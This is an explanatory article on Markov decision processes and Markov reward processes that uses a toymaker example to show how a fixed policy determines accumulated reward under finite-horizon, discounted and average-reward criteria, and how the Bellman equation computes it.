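# Markov decision processes and Markov reward processes: how a policy determines the reward a system accumulates

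## What is a Markov reward process, and how does a policy produce one?

A Markov reward process is a mathematical model of a system that moves at random from one state to another and collects numerical rewards, which may be negative, as it goes. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a decision maker that picks an action at each step, and the action affects both the reward and the next state. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to problems such as stock control and machine maintenance, developed these models from the 1950s on. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, now uses the MDP as its standard description of a task.

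A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov reward process. Anything we can compute about that process, most importantly its expected reward, is then a property of the policy.

### Chains and rewards

We begin with an example that involves no choices. A toymaker sells one toy at a time, and in each period the toy is either a success (state 1) or a failure (state 2). After a success, the next period is equally likely to bring success or failure. After a failure, the chance of success is 0.4 and the chance of another failure is 0.6. These probabilities form a transition matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) for state 1 and (0.4, 0.6) for state 2.

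The toymaker's fortunes have the Markov property, which means that the chance of a success next period depends on how the present toy is doing and on nothing earlier. In symbols, with $S_t$ for the state in period $t$,

$$P(S_{t+1}=s' \mid S_t=s, S_{t-1}, \ldots, S_0) = P(S_{t+1}=s' \mid S_t=s).$$

A process has the Markov property if its future is independent of its past, given its present. Booth (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes*, uses the term "Markov chain" only for a process that has this property, a discrete set of states, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The toymaker's process meets all three conditions.

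The Markov property is easier to satisfy because the modeller decides what goes into the state. If a toy's prospects depended on the last two toys, the modeller could use that pair as the state. There would be four states instead of two, and the Markov property would hold again. Longer memories need more states, and a memory of ten toys needs 1,024. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) defines a state as holding enough information that, together with the chosen action, it fully determines the transition probabilities and rewards. Calling something a state therefore assumes that it includes everything that matters. If it doesn't, the formulas below still produce numbers, but they can be wrong.

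Attaching a reward to each transition turns the chain into a Markov reward process. Two successes in a row earn 9, a success followed by a failure or a failure followed by a success earns 3, and two failures in a row lose 7. The toymaker's reward in a period is random because the next state is random, but its average is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6 from state 1 and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−7) = −3 from state 2. Booth points out that replacing random rewards with their averages loses no generality, which is true for questions about expected totals. The averages do leave out the spread, and a toymaker with little in the bank might care a good deal about the difference between a certain −3 and a gamble on 3 or −7.

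Rewards need not represent money, and many questions that don't seem to be about reward can be expressed in terms of expected total reward. In Booth's example, a gambler wins a dollar with probability 1/3 and loses one with probability 2/3 each round, and stops on reaching 4 dollars or 0. If the reward is 1 for reaching 4 dollars and 0 for everything else, the expected total reward is the probability that the gambler reaches 4 dollars. This probability is about 0.07 starting with one dollar, 0.2 with two and 0.47 with three.

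### Adding choices

Suppose the toymaker can advertise when the current toy is successful, or pay for research into a better toy when it is unsuccessful. Either action costs money now but raises the chance of having a successful toy next period.

| State | Action | Chance of success next | Chance of failure next | Reward if success next | Reward if failure next | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
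| 1 (success) | no advertising | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 (success) | advertise | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 (failure) | no research | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 | −7 | −3 |
| 2 (failure) | research | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | −19 | −5 |

This is very nearly a complete MDP. Puterman and Chan list five components: the states, the actions available in each state, the transition probabilities, the rewards, and the planning horizon, which is the stretch of time over which decisions are made. Only the horizon is missing from the table. Write $P(s'|s,a)$ for the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a,s')$ for the reward on that transition. The last column of the table is then

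$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, r(s,a,s'),$$

and $r(s,a)$ is the reward function of the MDP.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy specifies one action for each state, while a randomised policy gives each action a probability, written $\pi(a|s)$. A policy is stationary if the same rule applies in every period. The toymaker has two actions in each of two states, so there are four stationary deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones. Two of the deterministic policies are useful examples. Under Policy A, the toymaker never spends anything. Under Policy B, the toymaker advertises every success and does research after every failure.

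Policies can also depend on history. A toymaker might advertise every second success, say. The "Markov" in "Markov decision process" does not rule this out, although the name suggests that it does. As Puterman and Chan explain, the word describes the transition probabilities and rewards, which depend on the past only through the present state and action. The process that results from a history-dependent policy need not be a Markov chain at all. With the toymaker who advertises every second success, knowing that the present toy is a success is not enough to give the odds for the next one, because one also has to know whether the last success got a campaign. (Adding that fact to the state would repair the Markov property, as before.)

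History-dependent policies are seldom worth using in practice, because the storage they need grows exponentially with the horizon. Puterman and Chan also report that, for problems with no end date, some stationary deterministic policy is at least as good as every history-dependent and randomised one under several of the usual criteria. So "policy" on its own usually means a stationary policy that uses only the present state.

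### What fixing the policy does

Take such a policy $\pi$ and average over the actions it might choose:

$$P_\pi(s'|s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, P(s'|s,a), \qquad r_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, r(s,a).$$

The left-hand sides no longer contain actions. $P_\pi$ is an ordinary transition matrix and $r_\pi$ gives one reward per state, which together make a Markov reward process. This step is so routine that *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes it in the background section and works directly with the resulting process. The paper is about how transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can estimate the reward of a fixed policy.

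In state $s$, the probability of choosing action $a$ and then landing in $s'$ is $\pi(a|s)P(s'|s,a)$. Summing over the actions gives the total probability of landing in $s'$. This sum doesn't depend on earlier periods, because the policy uses only the present state and the transition probabilities use only the present state and action. With a history-dependent policy, the action probabilities could depend on earlier periods, and so could the sum.

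For a deterministic policy, each sum has a single term, so the reduction just selects one row of the table for each state. Policy A uses the first and third rows, which gives the original toymaker process without choices. Policy B uses the second and fourth, with transition rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) and expected rewards 4 and −5. A randomised policy averages the rows for each state, weighted by the probabilities of the actions. If the toymaker tosses a fair coin to decide whether to advertise a successful toy, state 1 has the transition row (0.65, 0.35) and an expected reward of 5.

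Averaging over actions loses the information about which action led where. *A quantum invitation to probability theory* (2020) keeps that information by treating each pair of a state and an action as one combined state. The pair $(s,a)$ then moves to the pair $(s',a')$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s')$, and the result is a larger Markov reward process. The book uses a basketball match as an illustration. A spectator watches a reward process, while the coach faces a decision process, in which a pass often reaches the other player but sometimes goes to the opponents. Once the coach has fixed a strategy, the match is again a reward process, now a series of states and actions. The smaller and larger processes give the same expected reward, but the larger one is useful for working out what a different action would have been worth.

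The expected reward of a policy is well defined because a starting state, a policy and the transition probabilities together determine a probability distribution over runs of states and actions. The probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and transitions. For an infinite run this product usually shrinks to zero, so it is not enough to define the distribution. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which guarantees a probability distribution over infinite runs that agrees with the probabilities of all the finite ones.

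### Earning now and leading somewhere

A policy affects reward through both formulas in the reduction. It determines the immediate reward through $r_\pi$ and the transitions to later states through $P_\pi$. The reinforcement learning textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as the defining feature of the subject: actions influence immediate rewards and also later states, and through those states, future rewards.

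In some problems only one of the two effects is present. If actions affected the reward but not the next state, the best policy would simply take the action with the largest $r(s,a)$ in each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a small example of the opposite case, with a starting state that always yields 0, a good state that always yields 1, and a bad state that always yields 0. The starting state has two actions, which differ only in their transition probabilities. Comparing immediate rewards can't show which action is better, because each state yields the same reward under every policy. Policies can differ only in $P_\pi$.

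The toymaker faces both effects at once, and they conflict. Policy B earns less than Policy A in state 1 (4 against 6) and also in state 2 (−5 against −3). Somebody who read only the expected-reward column would never pick it. Here is what happens to a toymaker who begins with a successful toy:

| Period | A: chance of being in state 1 | A: expected reward | A: total so far | B: chance of being in state 1 | B: expected reward | B: total so far |
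|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 0.78 | 2.02 | 8.22 |
| 4 | 0.445 | 1.005 | 9.56 | 0.778 | 2.002 | 10.22 |

The arithmetic uses only $P_\pi$ and $r_\pi$. Under Policy A, the second period begins in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5. The probability of being in state 1 in the third period is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, and the remaining entries in the column are calculated the same way.

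Policy B is behind by 2 after the first period. From the second period on, it earns more per period than Policy A because it has a successful toy on sale nearly 78% of the time, compared with less than 45% for Policy A. Its total moves ahead in the fourth period. The same is true when the system starts with a failure, where the totals are −1.44 for A and −1.77 for B after three periods, and −0.44 for A and 0.22 for B after four.

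So a toymaker who plans to close after three periods should prefer Policy A to Policy B, and one who will stay in business for four or more should prefer B. The model does not determine how many periods to consider, whether later periods should count for less (discounting), or whether only the long-run average matters.

### Where the models came from

Richard Bellman, a mathematician who was consulting for the RAND Corporation by the late 1940s, developed dynamic programming, the general theory of making decisions in stages. Xie and colleagues credit the Markov reward process to his 1957 work. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games had in a sense already covered MDPs, because an MDP is a stochastic game with one player, but people noticed the connection only later.

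The engineer Ronald Howard came to the subject through a practical problem, the mailing of catalogues by the American retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company. The problem led to his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (1958), which grew into the book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960). The problem itself went unpublished for years. Howard describes it in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes*, a 1978 recollection that a journal reprinted with an addendum in 2002. The model had about 50 states, with a transition each season. The reward was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues mailed. The transition probabilities came from special runs of the company's addressing machinery, without which the project would not have been feasible.

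The best policy differed from the one Sears had been using. It also differed from the policy with the highest expected immediate return, because it balanced that return against the effect on later transitions, as in the smaller toymaker example. According to Howard, the model predicted a gain in profitability of a few per cent, worth several million dollars a year, and results from a closely monitored group of customers and later from the full customer list confirmed the predictions. This account rests on Howard's memory. When asked about the data, Howard supposed that they were buried in company archives. The work prompted Howard to look for a more direct way to find the best policy, which led to policy iteration. Because the details were confidential, the 1960 book used what Howard calls "artificial examples" instead.

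Reliability engineers also use reward processes, usually without a decision maker. The state typically records which parts of a machine or network are working, time runs continuously, and each state earns reward at some rate, such as the hourly output possible with the parts still working. The engineers want to know how much the system will deliver by a given date, or how long it will take to deliver a given amount. *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (Howard, 1964) describes one such system, a group of machines that earns profit according to how many are running and incurs a fixed charge whenever one breaks down.

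Engineers in this tradition often say "Markov reward model" where others say "Markov reward process", and the shorter phrase "reward model" now has several meanings. In reliability work it means the whole process, including the transitions. Poupart (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture slides on reinforcement learning, uses it for the reward function alone, which in the slides' stock-control example is sales minus costs and storage. People who train language models use it for a neural network trained to score behaviour, in place of a reward function that nobody knows how to write down. "Learned reward model" is the safest name for such a network.

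Confusing these leads to mistakes, because a reward function, whether given or learned, does not determine how much reward a system will accumulate. With the same reward function, policies A and B have expected total rewards of 9.56 and 10.22 after four periods.

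## What counts as accumulated reward, and can the choice change which policy is best?

People usually measure a policy's expected reward in one of four ways: the total over a fixed number of periods, the total until the process stops, a total in which later rewards count for less, or the long-run average per period. Which policy is best can depend on the measure used, as it does for the toymaker.

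### Totals

The expected total over $N$ periods, starting from state $s$ and following policy $\pi$, is

$$V_N(s) = E_s^\pi\big[r(S_0,A_0) + r(S_1,A_1) + \cdots + r(S_{N-1},A_{N-1})\big].$$

The total reward over a fixed number of steps is finite for every policy as long as individual rewards are bounded. It suits a contract, a season or anything else with a known end. The modeller can add a terminal reward for whatever remains at the end, such as unsold stock.

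When the end is known, the best action usually depends on how much time is left. Over three periods, a toymaker who can change actions between periods can beat both Policy A and Policy B. Spending in the last period is pointless because there is no next toy to improve. From a successful start, spending only in the first two periods gives an expected total reward of 10.22, compared with 8.55 for A and 8.22 for B.

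Spieksma (2015), in lecture notes also titled *Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example in which the best choice changes before the last period. An investor starts with €10,000 and stakes €10,000 on one of two companies each year for five years. The safe company doubles the stake with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns it. The risky one doubles it with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. The risky company has the higher expected profit (€2,000 a year against €1,000), but an investor who loses the last €10,000 can't continue. So an investor with only €10,000 should choose the safe company with four or five years left, and the risky one with three or fewer.

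Other processes stop at a time that nobody sets in advance, as when a machine fails or a game ends. The modeller represents the end as an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which earns nothing, and lets the horizon grow:

$$V_\infty(s) = \lim_{N\to\infty} V_N(s).$$

Gouberman and Siegle (2014), in *Markov Reward Models and Markov Decision Processes in Discrete and Continuous Time*, show that this total exists only if the process earns zero on every transition once it has entered the set of states it will never leave. Their example is a queue whose server earns $100 for each finished job and loses $1,000 for each job turned away. The penalties outweigh the earnings, so the total falls without limit. But the expected earnings up to the first job turned away are finite, about $1,222 if the system starts idle.

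When there are choices, some policies may never reach the end. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give two standard conditions under which the best total is still finite. At least one policy must reach the end with certainty, and any policy that might never reach it must have an expected total of minus infinity from some starting state. Finding a route when every step has a negative reward is a problem of this kind.

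The toymaker's business has no end state, so the totals of A and B both grow to infinity and don't show which is better.

### Discounting, and where A and B change places

Discounting keeps an endless total finite by multiplying reward by $\gamma$, a number below 1, for each period of delay:

$$V_\gamma(s) = E_s^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(S_t, A_t)\right].$$

If no single reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, this total can't exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size.

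We can also read $\gamma$ as a survival probability. Suppose the business closes after each period with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the toymaker does. It earns the reward $t$ periods ahead only if it survives $t$ times, which has probability $\gamma^t$. The expected undiscounted total until closure is therefore $V_\gamma$. Gouberman and Siegle define discounted reward this way, as the total over a random lifetime with mean $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 periods when $\gamma = 0.9$.

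Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, list other interpretations of $\gamma$, including an interest rate of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ and impatience. They also warn that a constant $\gamma$ can be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on states or actions. A real toymaker, for example, is presumably more likely to close after a run of failures.

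To find out how the choice of $\gamma$ affects the toymaker, start with how much more a successful toy is worth than a failed one. Call this gap $\Delta$. Under Policy A the immediate rewards differ by 6 − (−3) = 9, and under Policy B by 4 − (−5) = 9. After that, the only advantage of starting with a success is a higher chance of another success, by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 under A and 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 under B. So under both policies

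$$\Delta = 9 + 0.1\gamma\Delta, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \Delta = \frac{9}{1-0.1\gamma}.$$

Now compare the policies. In either state, B costs 2 more than A this period and raises the chance of a success next period by 0.3. A success next period is worth $\gamma\Delta$ more than a failure. Because the gap is the same under both policies, B's lead over A is the same from both starting states. Call it $D$. It consists of this period's net benefit plus the discounted lead from the next period on:

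$$D = -2 + 0.3\gamma\Delta + \gamma D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{2.9\gamma - 2}{(1-\gamma)(1-0.1\gamma)}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends only on $2.9\gamma - 2$. Policy A is better when $\gamma$ is below 20/29 (about 0.69), and Policy B is better above it. The two remaining deterministic policies, which spend in one state but not the other, never beat the better of A and B. If $\gamma$ is read as the probability of surviving each period, 20/29 corresponds to an expected lifetime of 29/9, or about 3.2 periods.

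### Gain and bias

The long-run average reward per period, or gain, is

$$g(s) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N} V_N(s).$$

For a stationary policy and finitely many states, this limit always exists, even if the process never settles down. In Gouberman and Siegle's example, the process alternates forever between two states with rewards 2 and 4, so the gain is 3. The gain suits systems that run for a long time with no natural end, such as a warehouse or a telephone exchange.

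Under Policy A, the toymaker has a successful toy 4/9 of the time in the long run, so the gain is 4/9 × 6 + 5/9 × (−3) = 1. Under Policy B, the toymaker has a successful toy 7/9 of the time, so the gain is 7/9 × 4 + 2/9 × (−5) = 2. B's gain is twice A's, whichever state the toymaker starts in.

The bias $h(s)$ of a state accounts for the early rewards that the gain leaves out. It is the sum, over all periods, of the expected reward minus the gain. Starting from a success, Policy A has expected rewards of 6, 1.5, 1.05, 1.005 and so on. Subtracting the gain of 1 leaves 5, 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 and so on, which add up to 50/9, or about 5.56. Starting from a failure, its bias is −4.44. Policy B has a bias of 2.22 after a success and −7.78 after a failure.

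Gain and bias together give a good approximation to the total over a long fixed horizon. As van der Wal (2010) shows in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*,

$$V_N(s) = N g(s) + h(s) + \text{a term that vanishes as } N \text{ grows},$$

provided the process doesn't cycle with a fixed period (if it does, the total swings around this line). For the toymaker the last term is tiny after a few periods. Over four periods from a successful start, gain and bias alone give 4 × 1 + 5.56 = 9.56 for A and 4 × 2 + 2.22 = 10.22 for B, the same totals as before. B starts with a handicap of 3.33 and makes up 1 per period, which is why it takes the lead in the fourth.

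### As the discount factor approaches 1

The discounted value can be split in the same way. Take the gain out of every period's reward. A steady reward of $g$ per period has the discounted total $g/(1-\gamma)$. The leftovers are the terms that make up the bias, now discounted, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 their sum approaches the bias itself. Hence

$$V_\gamma(s) = \frac{g(s)}{1-\gamma} + h(s) + \text{a term that vanishes as } \gamma \to 1.$$

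Dewanto and Gallagher trace this expansion to a 1962 paper by the statistician David Blackwell. The expansion is accurate for the toymaker even at a discount factor of 0.5. The values below are for a toymaker who starts with a successful toy.

| $\gamma$ | A: exact value | A: gain/(1−γ) + bias | B: exact value | B: gain/(1−γ) + bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.26 | 7.56 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
| 0.9 | 15.49 | 15.56 | 22.20 | 22.22 |
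| 0.99 | 105.55 | 105.56 | 202.22 | 202.22 |

The expansion relates the four measures. The expected lifetime $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears where the fixed-horizon formula has $N$. Multiplying the discounted value by $1-\gamma$ and letting $\gamma$ approach 1 gives the gain. If the process ends in a state with zero reward, the gain is zero, so the first term disappears and the bias is the total reward until the end.

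When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, so that future rewards are discounted very little, any difference in gain outweighs any difference in bias, because the gain is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted value. If two policies have the same gain, the one with the higher bias is better.

### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state for all discount factors close enough to 1. Policy B is Blackwell-optimal for the toymaker because it is best for every $\gamma$ above 20/29.

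Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) present a proof similar to the toymaker calculation in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The discounted value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, and so is the difference between two policies' values. Unless this difference is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors. There are finitely many deterministic policies and states to compare, so above some discount factor less than 1, the rankings stop changing. A policy that is best just above that point therefore remains best as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

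Before that point the ranking can switch back and forth. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, a first action earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while a second earns nothing now, then 6, then loses 8. The second has a value of $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$, which is above 1 only when $\gamma$ is between 1/4 and 1/2. The first action is better again above 1/2, so comparing only $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.4$ could wrongly suggest that patience favours the second. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, given enough states, even two policies can change places any number of times.

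Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a bound on $\gamma$ above which a Blackwell-optimal policy is guaranteed. The bound depends on the number of states and the sizes of the numbers in the model. For the toymaker, $\gamma$ has to be within about $2 \times 10^{-25}$ of 1 to meet the bound, although any value above 0.69 would be enough. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish a number that close to 1 from 1 itself. The bound is useful mainly in theory, where it yields an algorithm that finds average-optimal policies in polynomial time without any assumption about how the states connect.

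Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible gain, but a policy with the highest gain need not be Blackwell-optimal. If the toymaker lost a million in the first period and followed Policy B from then on, the gain would still be 2, because a million averaged over ever more periods goes to zero. Any loss confined to a finite stretch of time likewise leaves the gain unchanged, but it does lower the bias. Two policies can also tie on both gain and bias. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example in which each policy earns a total of 2 before the rewards stop, and only discounting can break the tie.

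### When the starting state matters for ever

The toymaker can always get from success to failure and back, so the starting state affects the bias but not the gain. When some decisions are irreversible, the best gain can also depend on the starting state. Suppose a buyer offers the toymaker 1.5 per period for life in exchange for the business. A toymaker who has already sold can't get the business back and has a gain of 1.5, while one who still owns it can have a gain of 2 by following Policy B and never selling.

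An MDP is called multichain if some policy splits the states into two or more groups that the process never leaves once it has entered them. Yu and Heidt argue that practically any real system with irrevocable decisions is of this kind, and mention a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb again. The best gain then satisfies two nested equations:

$$g(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, g(s'), \qquad g(s) + h(s) = \max_{a \in A_*(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, h(s') \Big\},$$

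where $A_*(s)$ contains the actions that attain the maximum in the first equation. The first equation rules out actions that give up long-run prospects, such as selling, and the second chooses among the rest. (The function $h$ plays the part of the bias here, though the equations don't determine it uniquely.)

Learning is harder in this setting. With discounting, each round of the standard calculation shrinks the error by at least the factor $\gamma$. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) points out that without discounting, the only guarantee is that the error doesn't grow. A tiny change in policy can also make the gain jump. A toymaker who follows Policy B and never sells has a gain of 2, but a one-in-a-million chance of selling each period lowers the gain to 1.5, because the toymaker will eventually sell.

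Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, avoid these jumps by considering only policies that give every action some positive probability. Among those policies the gain changes continuously, and they prove that their method, which improves a policy in small steps, gets close to the best of them. This restriction can exclude policies with higher gain. Every policy they consider eventually sells the business, so the best gain their guarantee covers is 1.5, not 2.

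Yu and Heidt's October 2026 paper has no such restriction, but the learner must know in advance which states each action can lead to. Their method uses this information to divide the states into regions within which the process can move freely. It learns the best gain inside each region, then determines whether to stay there or leave for a better region. They prove that the estimates converge to the best gain and that the policies attain it after a finite time. They also report that this basic version can do badly in the early periods, which do not affect the gain, and they add two variants that do better.

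### Does discounting suit tasks that never end?

Most reinforcement learning uses discounting, including for continuing tasks, which have no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting is a mistake for continuing tasks. Their main objection concerns large problems, where a program can't store a separate action for each state and has to use a compact formula such as a neural network. The formula can represent only some policies, usually not including the best one. The program then needs to find the best policy the formula can represent, but under discounting there may not be one.

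Suppose the toymaker's budget must fund exactly one activity, either advertising every success or researching every failure. With $\gamma = 0.5$, research is worth 7 from a successful start and advertising 6.25. From a failure, research is worth −3 and advertising −2.5, so neither policy is better from both states. Advertising has the higher gain, about 1.67 compared with 1.42 for research.

Averaging the discounted values over states requires choosing weights. Naik and colleagues object to weighting by the starting states, because a long-lived system may never return to them. If the weights are the shares of time the policy spends in each state, the weighted value is exactly $g/(1-\gamma)$ for any $\gamma$, so maximising it is the same as maximising the gain. Naik and colleagues also argue that raising $\gamma$ towards 1 doesn't make discounting work well in practice, because nobody knows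 in advance how high is high enough and most learning algorithms become unstable as $\gamma$ increases. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) makes many of the same arguments and recommends average reward as the more principled choice for continuing tasks.

One argument for discounting is that it describes some problems correctly. If the toymaker faces a fixed chance of closure each period, the discounted value from today's state is the quantity to maximise, and the objection about weights does not apply. Discounting also has practical advantages. Dewanto and Gallagher, who favour average-reward methods overall, grant that the discounted theory works however the states connect, that its calculations reliably converge, and that a lower $\gamma$ makes estimates from data less noisy, though it adds some statistical bias. With a high enough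 $\gamma$, the discounted value also reflects early losses that the gain leaves out.

For tasks that do end, the total reward is a natural objective. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies discounting to language models working through problems that each end after a limited number of steps. Discounting shrinks the reward for a correct answer with every extra step, which favours shorter reasoning. The paper proves that for any finite set of such problems and a finite set of policies, a single discount factor below 1 is high enough that the best discounted policy is also best without discounting.

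For continuing tasks, Naik and colleagues seem right that a program with a restricted set of policies needs a single number to maximise, and that an arbitrary $\gamma$ doesn't supply one. But they define their preferred number, the average reward, for processes whose long-run behaviour doesn't depend on the starting state. In a multichain problem the gain itself varies with the starting state, and each of two policies can again be better from a different start. Lee and Ryu handle this by averaging the gain over a distribution of starting states, so they too have to decide how much each start should count.

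## How is the expected reward of a fixed policy computed when the model is known?

Adding up a policy's expected rewards period by period works for a short horizon, but with an infinite horizon the sum has infinitely many terms. The Bellman equation replaces this infinite sum with one linear equation per state. Below, $P$ and $r$ denote the policy's transition matrix $P_\pi$ and reward vector $r_\pi$.

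### The Bellman equation and its solution

The discounted return is this period's reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next period on. By the Markov property, the expected return from the next period on depends only on the next state. The policy is also the same next period as it is now, so this expected return is simply the next state's value. Hence

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\, V(s').$$

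For the toymaker under Policy A with $\gamma = 0.9$, the two equations are

$$V(1) = 6 + 0.9\,[0.5\,V(1) + 0.5\,V(2)], \qquad V(2) = -3 + 0.9\,[0.4\,V(1) + 0.6\,V(2)].$$

Their solution is $V(1) \approx 15.49$ and $V(2) \approx 5.60$. The same calculation for Policy B gives 22.20 and 12.31.

With many states it is easier to use matrices. The equations become $V = r + \gamma P V$. Moving the unknowns to one side gives $(I - \gamma P)V = r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and so

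$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r.$$

This formula makes sense only if the inverse exists. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give a short proof that it does. Let $\|x\|$ be the size of the largest entry of a vector $x$, ignoring signs. Each entry of $Px$ is a weighted average of the entries of $x$, so $\|Px\|$ can't exceed $\|x\|$. Therefore

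$$\|(I-\gamma P)x\| \;\ge\; \|x\| - \gamma\|Px\| \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\|x\|.$$

The right-hand side is positive unless $x$ is zero. If two different vectors solved the Bellman equation, their difference $x$ would satisfy $(I-\gamma P)x = 0$, which the inequality rules out. A linear system with as many equations as unknowns and at most one solution for each right-hand side has exactly one. The proof requires $\gamma < 1$ because with $\gamma = 1$, adding the same number to every state's value leaves the equation true, so the solution can't be unique.

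The inequality also limits how much errors in the rewards can change the values. If each expected reward is off by at most 0.1, each value is off by at most $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Mistakes in the transition probabilities matter too, and in practice a "known" model is often an estimate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes model-based reinforcement learning as first estimating the transitions and rewards, then calculating as if the estimates were accurate. Suppose a toymaker using Policy A thinks the chance of a second success in a row is 0.51 when it is really 0.50. The calculated value of a successful toy is then 15.95 instead of 15.49, because the error recurs every time the toy is a success.

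### Occupancy measures

The inverse matrix has a concrete meaning. Substituting the Bellman equation into itself again and again gives

$$(I-\gamma P)^{-1} = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \cdots.$$

The entry of $P^t$ in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability of being in $s'$ after $t$ periods when starting from $s$. So each entry of the inverse is an expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. For Policy A at $\gamma = 0.9$,

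$$(I-\gamma P)^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ 3.96 & 6.04 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row adds up to 10, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying a row by $1-\gamma$ turns it into shares that add up to 1, and these shares are the occupancy measure:

$$d_s(s') = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(S_t = s' \mid S_0 = s).$$

If the business starts with a successful toy, the occupancy measure over (success, failure) is about (0.505, 0.495) under Policy A and (0.802, 0.198) under Policy B. If the business closes after each period with probability 0.1, these are the probabilities that its last toy is a success or a failure.

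The value is the average reward under these shares, scaled up by the expected lifetime:

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s'} d_s(s')\, r(s').$$

This gives 10 × (0.505 × 6 − 0.495 × 3) ≈ 15.49 for Policy A and 10 × (0.802 × 4 − 0.198 × 5) ≈ 22.20 for Policy B, with both totals calculated from unrounded values.

The occupancy measure doesn't depend on the rewards, so if they change, finding a policy's new value doesn't require solving the Bellman equation again. Suppose the toymaker has to pay a storage charge of 1 in every period with an unsuccessful toy. From a successful start, this lowers the value of Policy A by 4.95 and that of Policy B by 1.98.

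One can also find the occupancy measure without inverting a matrix. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the starting state, then

$$d(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_s d(s)\, P(s'|s).$$

The first term accounts for the starting period and the second for arrivals from other periods. This system uses the same matrix as the Bellman equation, with rows and columns exchanged. Solving the Bellman equation gives the value from every starting state for one set of rewards. The solution to this system applies to a single starting distribution, but it can be used to compute the value for any set of rewards.

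For a randomised policy, the share of time spent in state $s$ taking action $a$ is $d(s)\,\pi(a|s)$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, these shares approach the long-run shares, for which Belomestny and colleagues state the same product rule.

### Repeated sweeps

Instead of solving the equations directly, we can start with any guess $V_0$ and keep applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

$$V_{k+1} = r + \gamma P V_k.$$

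Each application is a sweep through all the states. These are the results for the toymaker at $\gamma = 0.9$, starting from a guess of zero:

| Sweeps | A, from success | A, from failure | B, from success | B, from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | −3.00 | 4.00 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 7.35 | −2.46 | 5.98 | −3.83 |
| 3 | 8.20 | −1.68 | 7.62 | −2.27 |
| 4 | 8.93 | −0.96 | 9.08 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 9.59 | −0.30 | 10.39 | 0.50 |
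| 10 | 12.01 | 2.12 | 15.22 | 5.33 |
| 20 | 14.28 | 4.39 | 19.77 | 9.88 |
| 50 | 15.44 | 5.55 | 22.09 | 12.20 |
| Exact | 15.49 | 5.60 | 22.20 | 12.31 |

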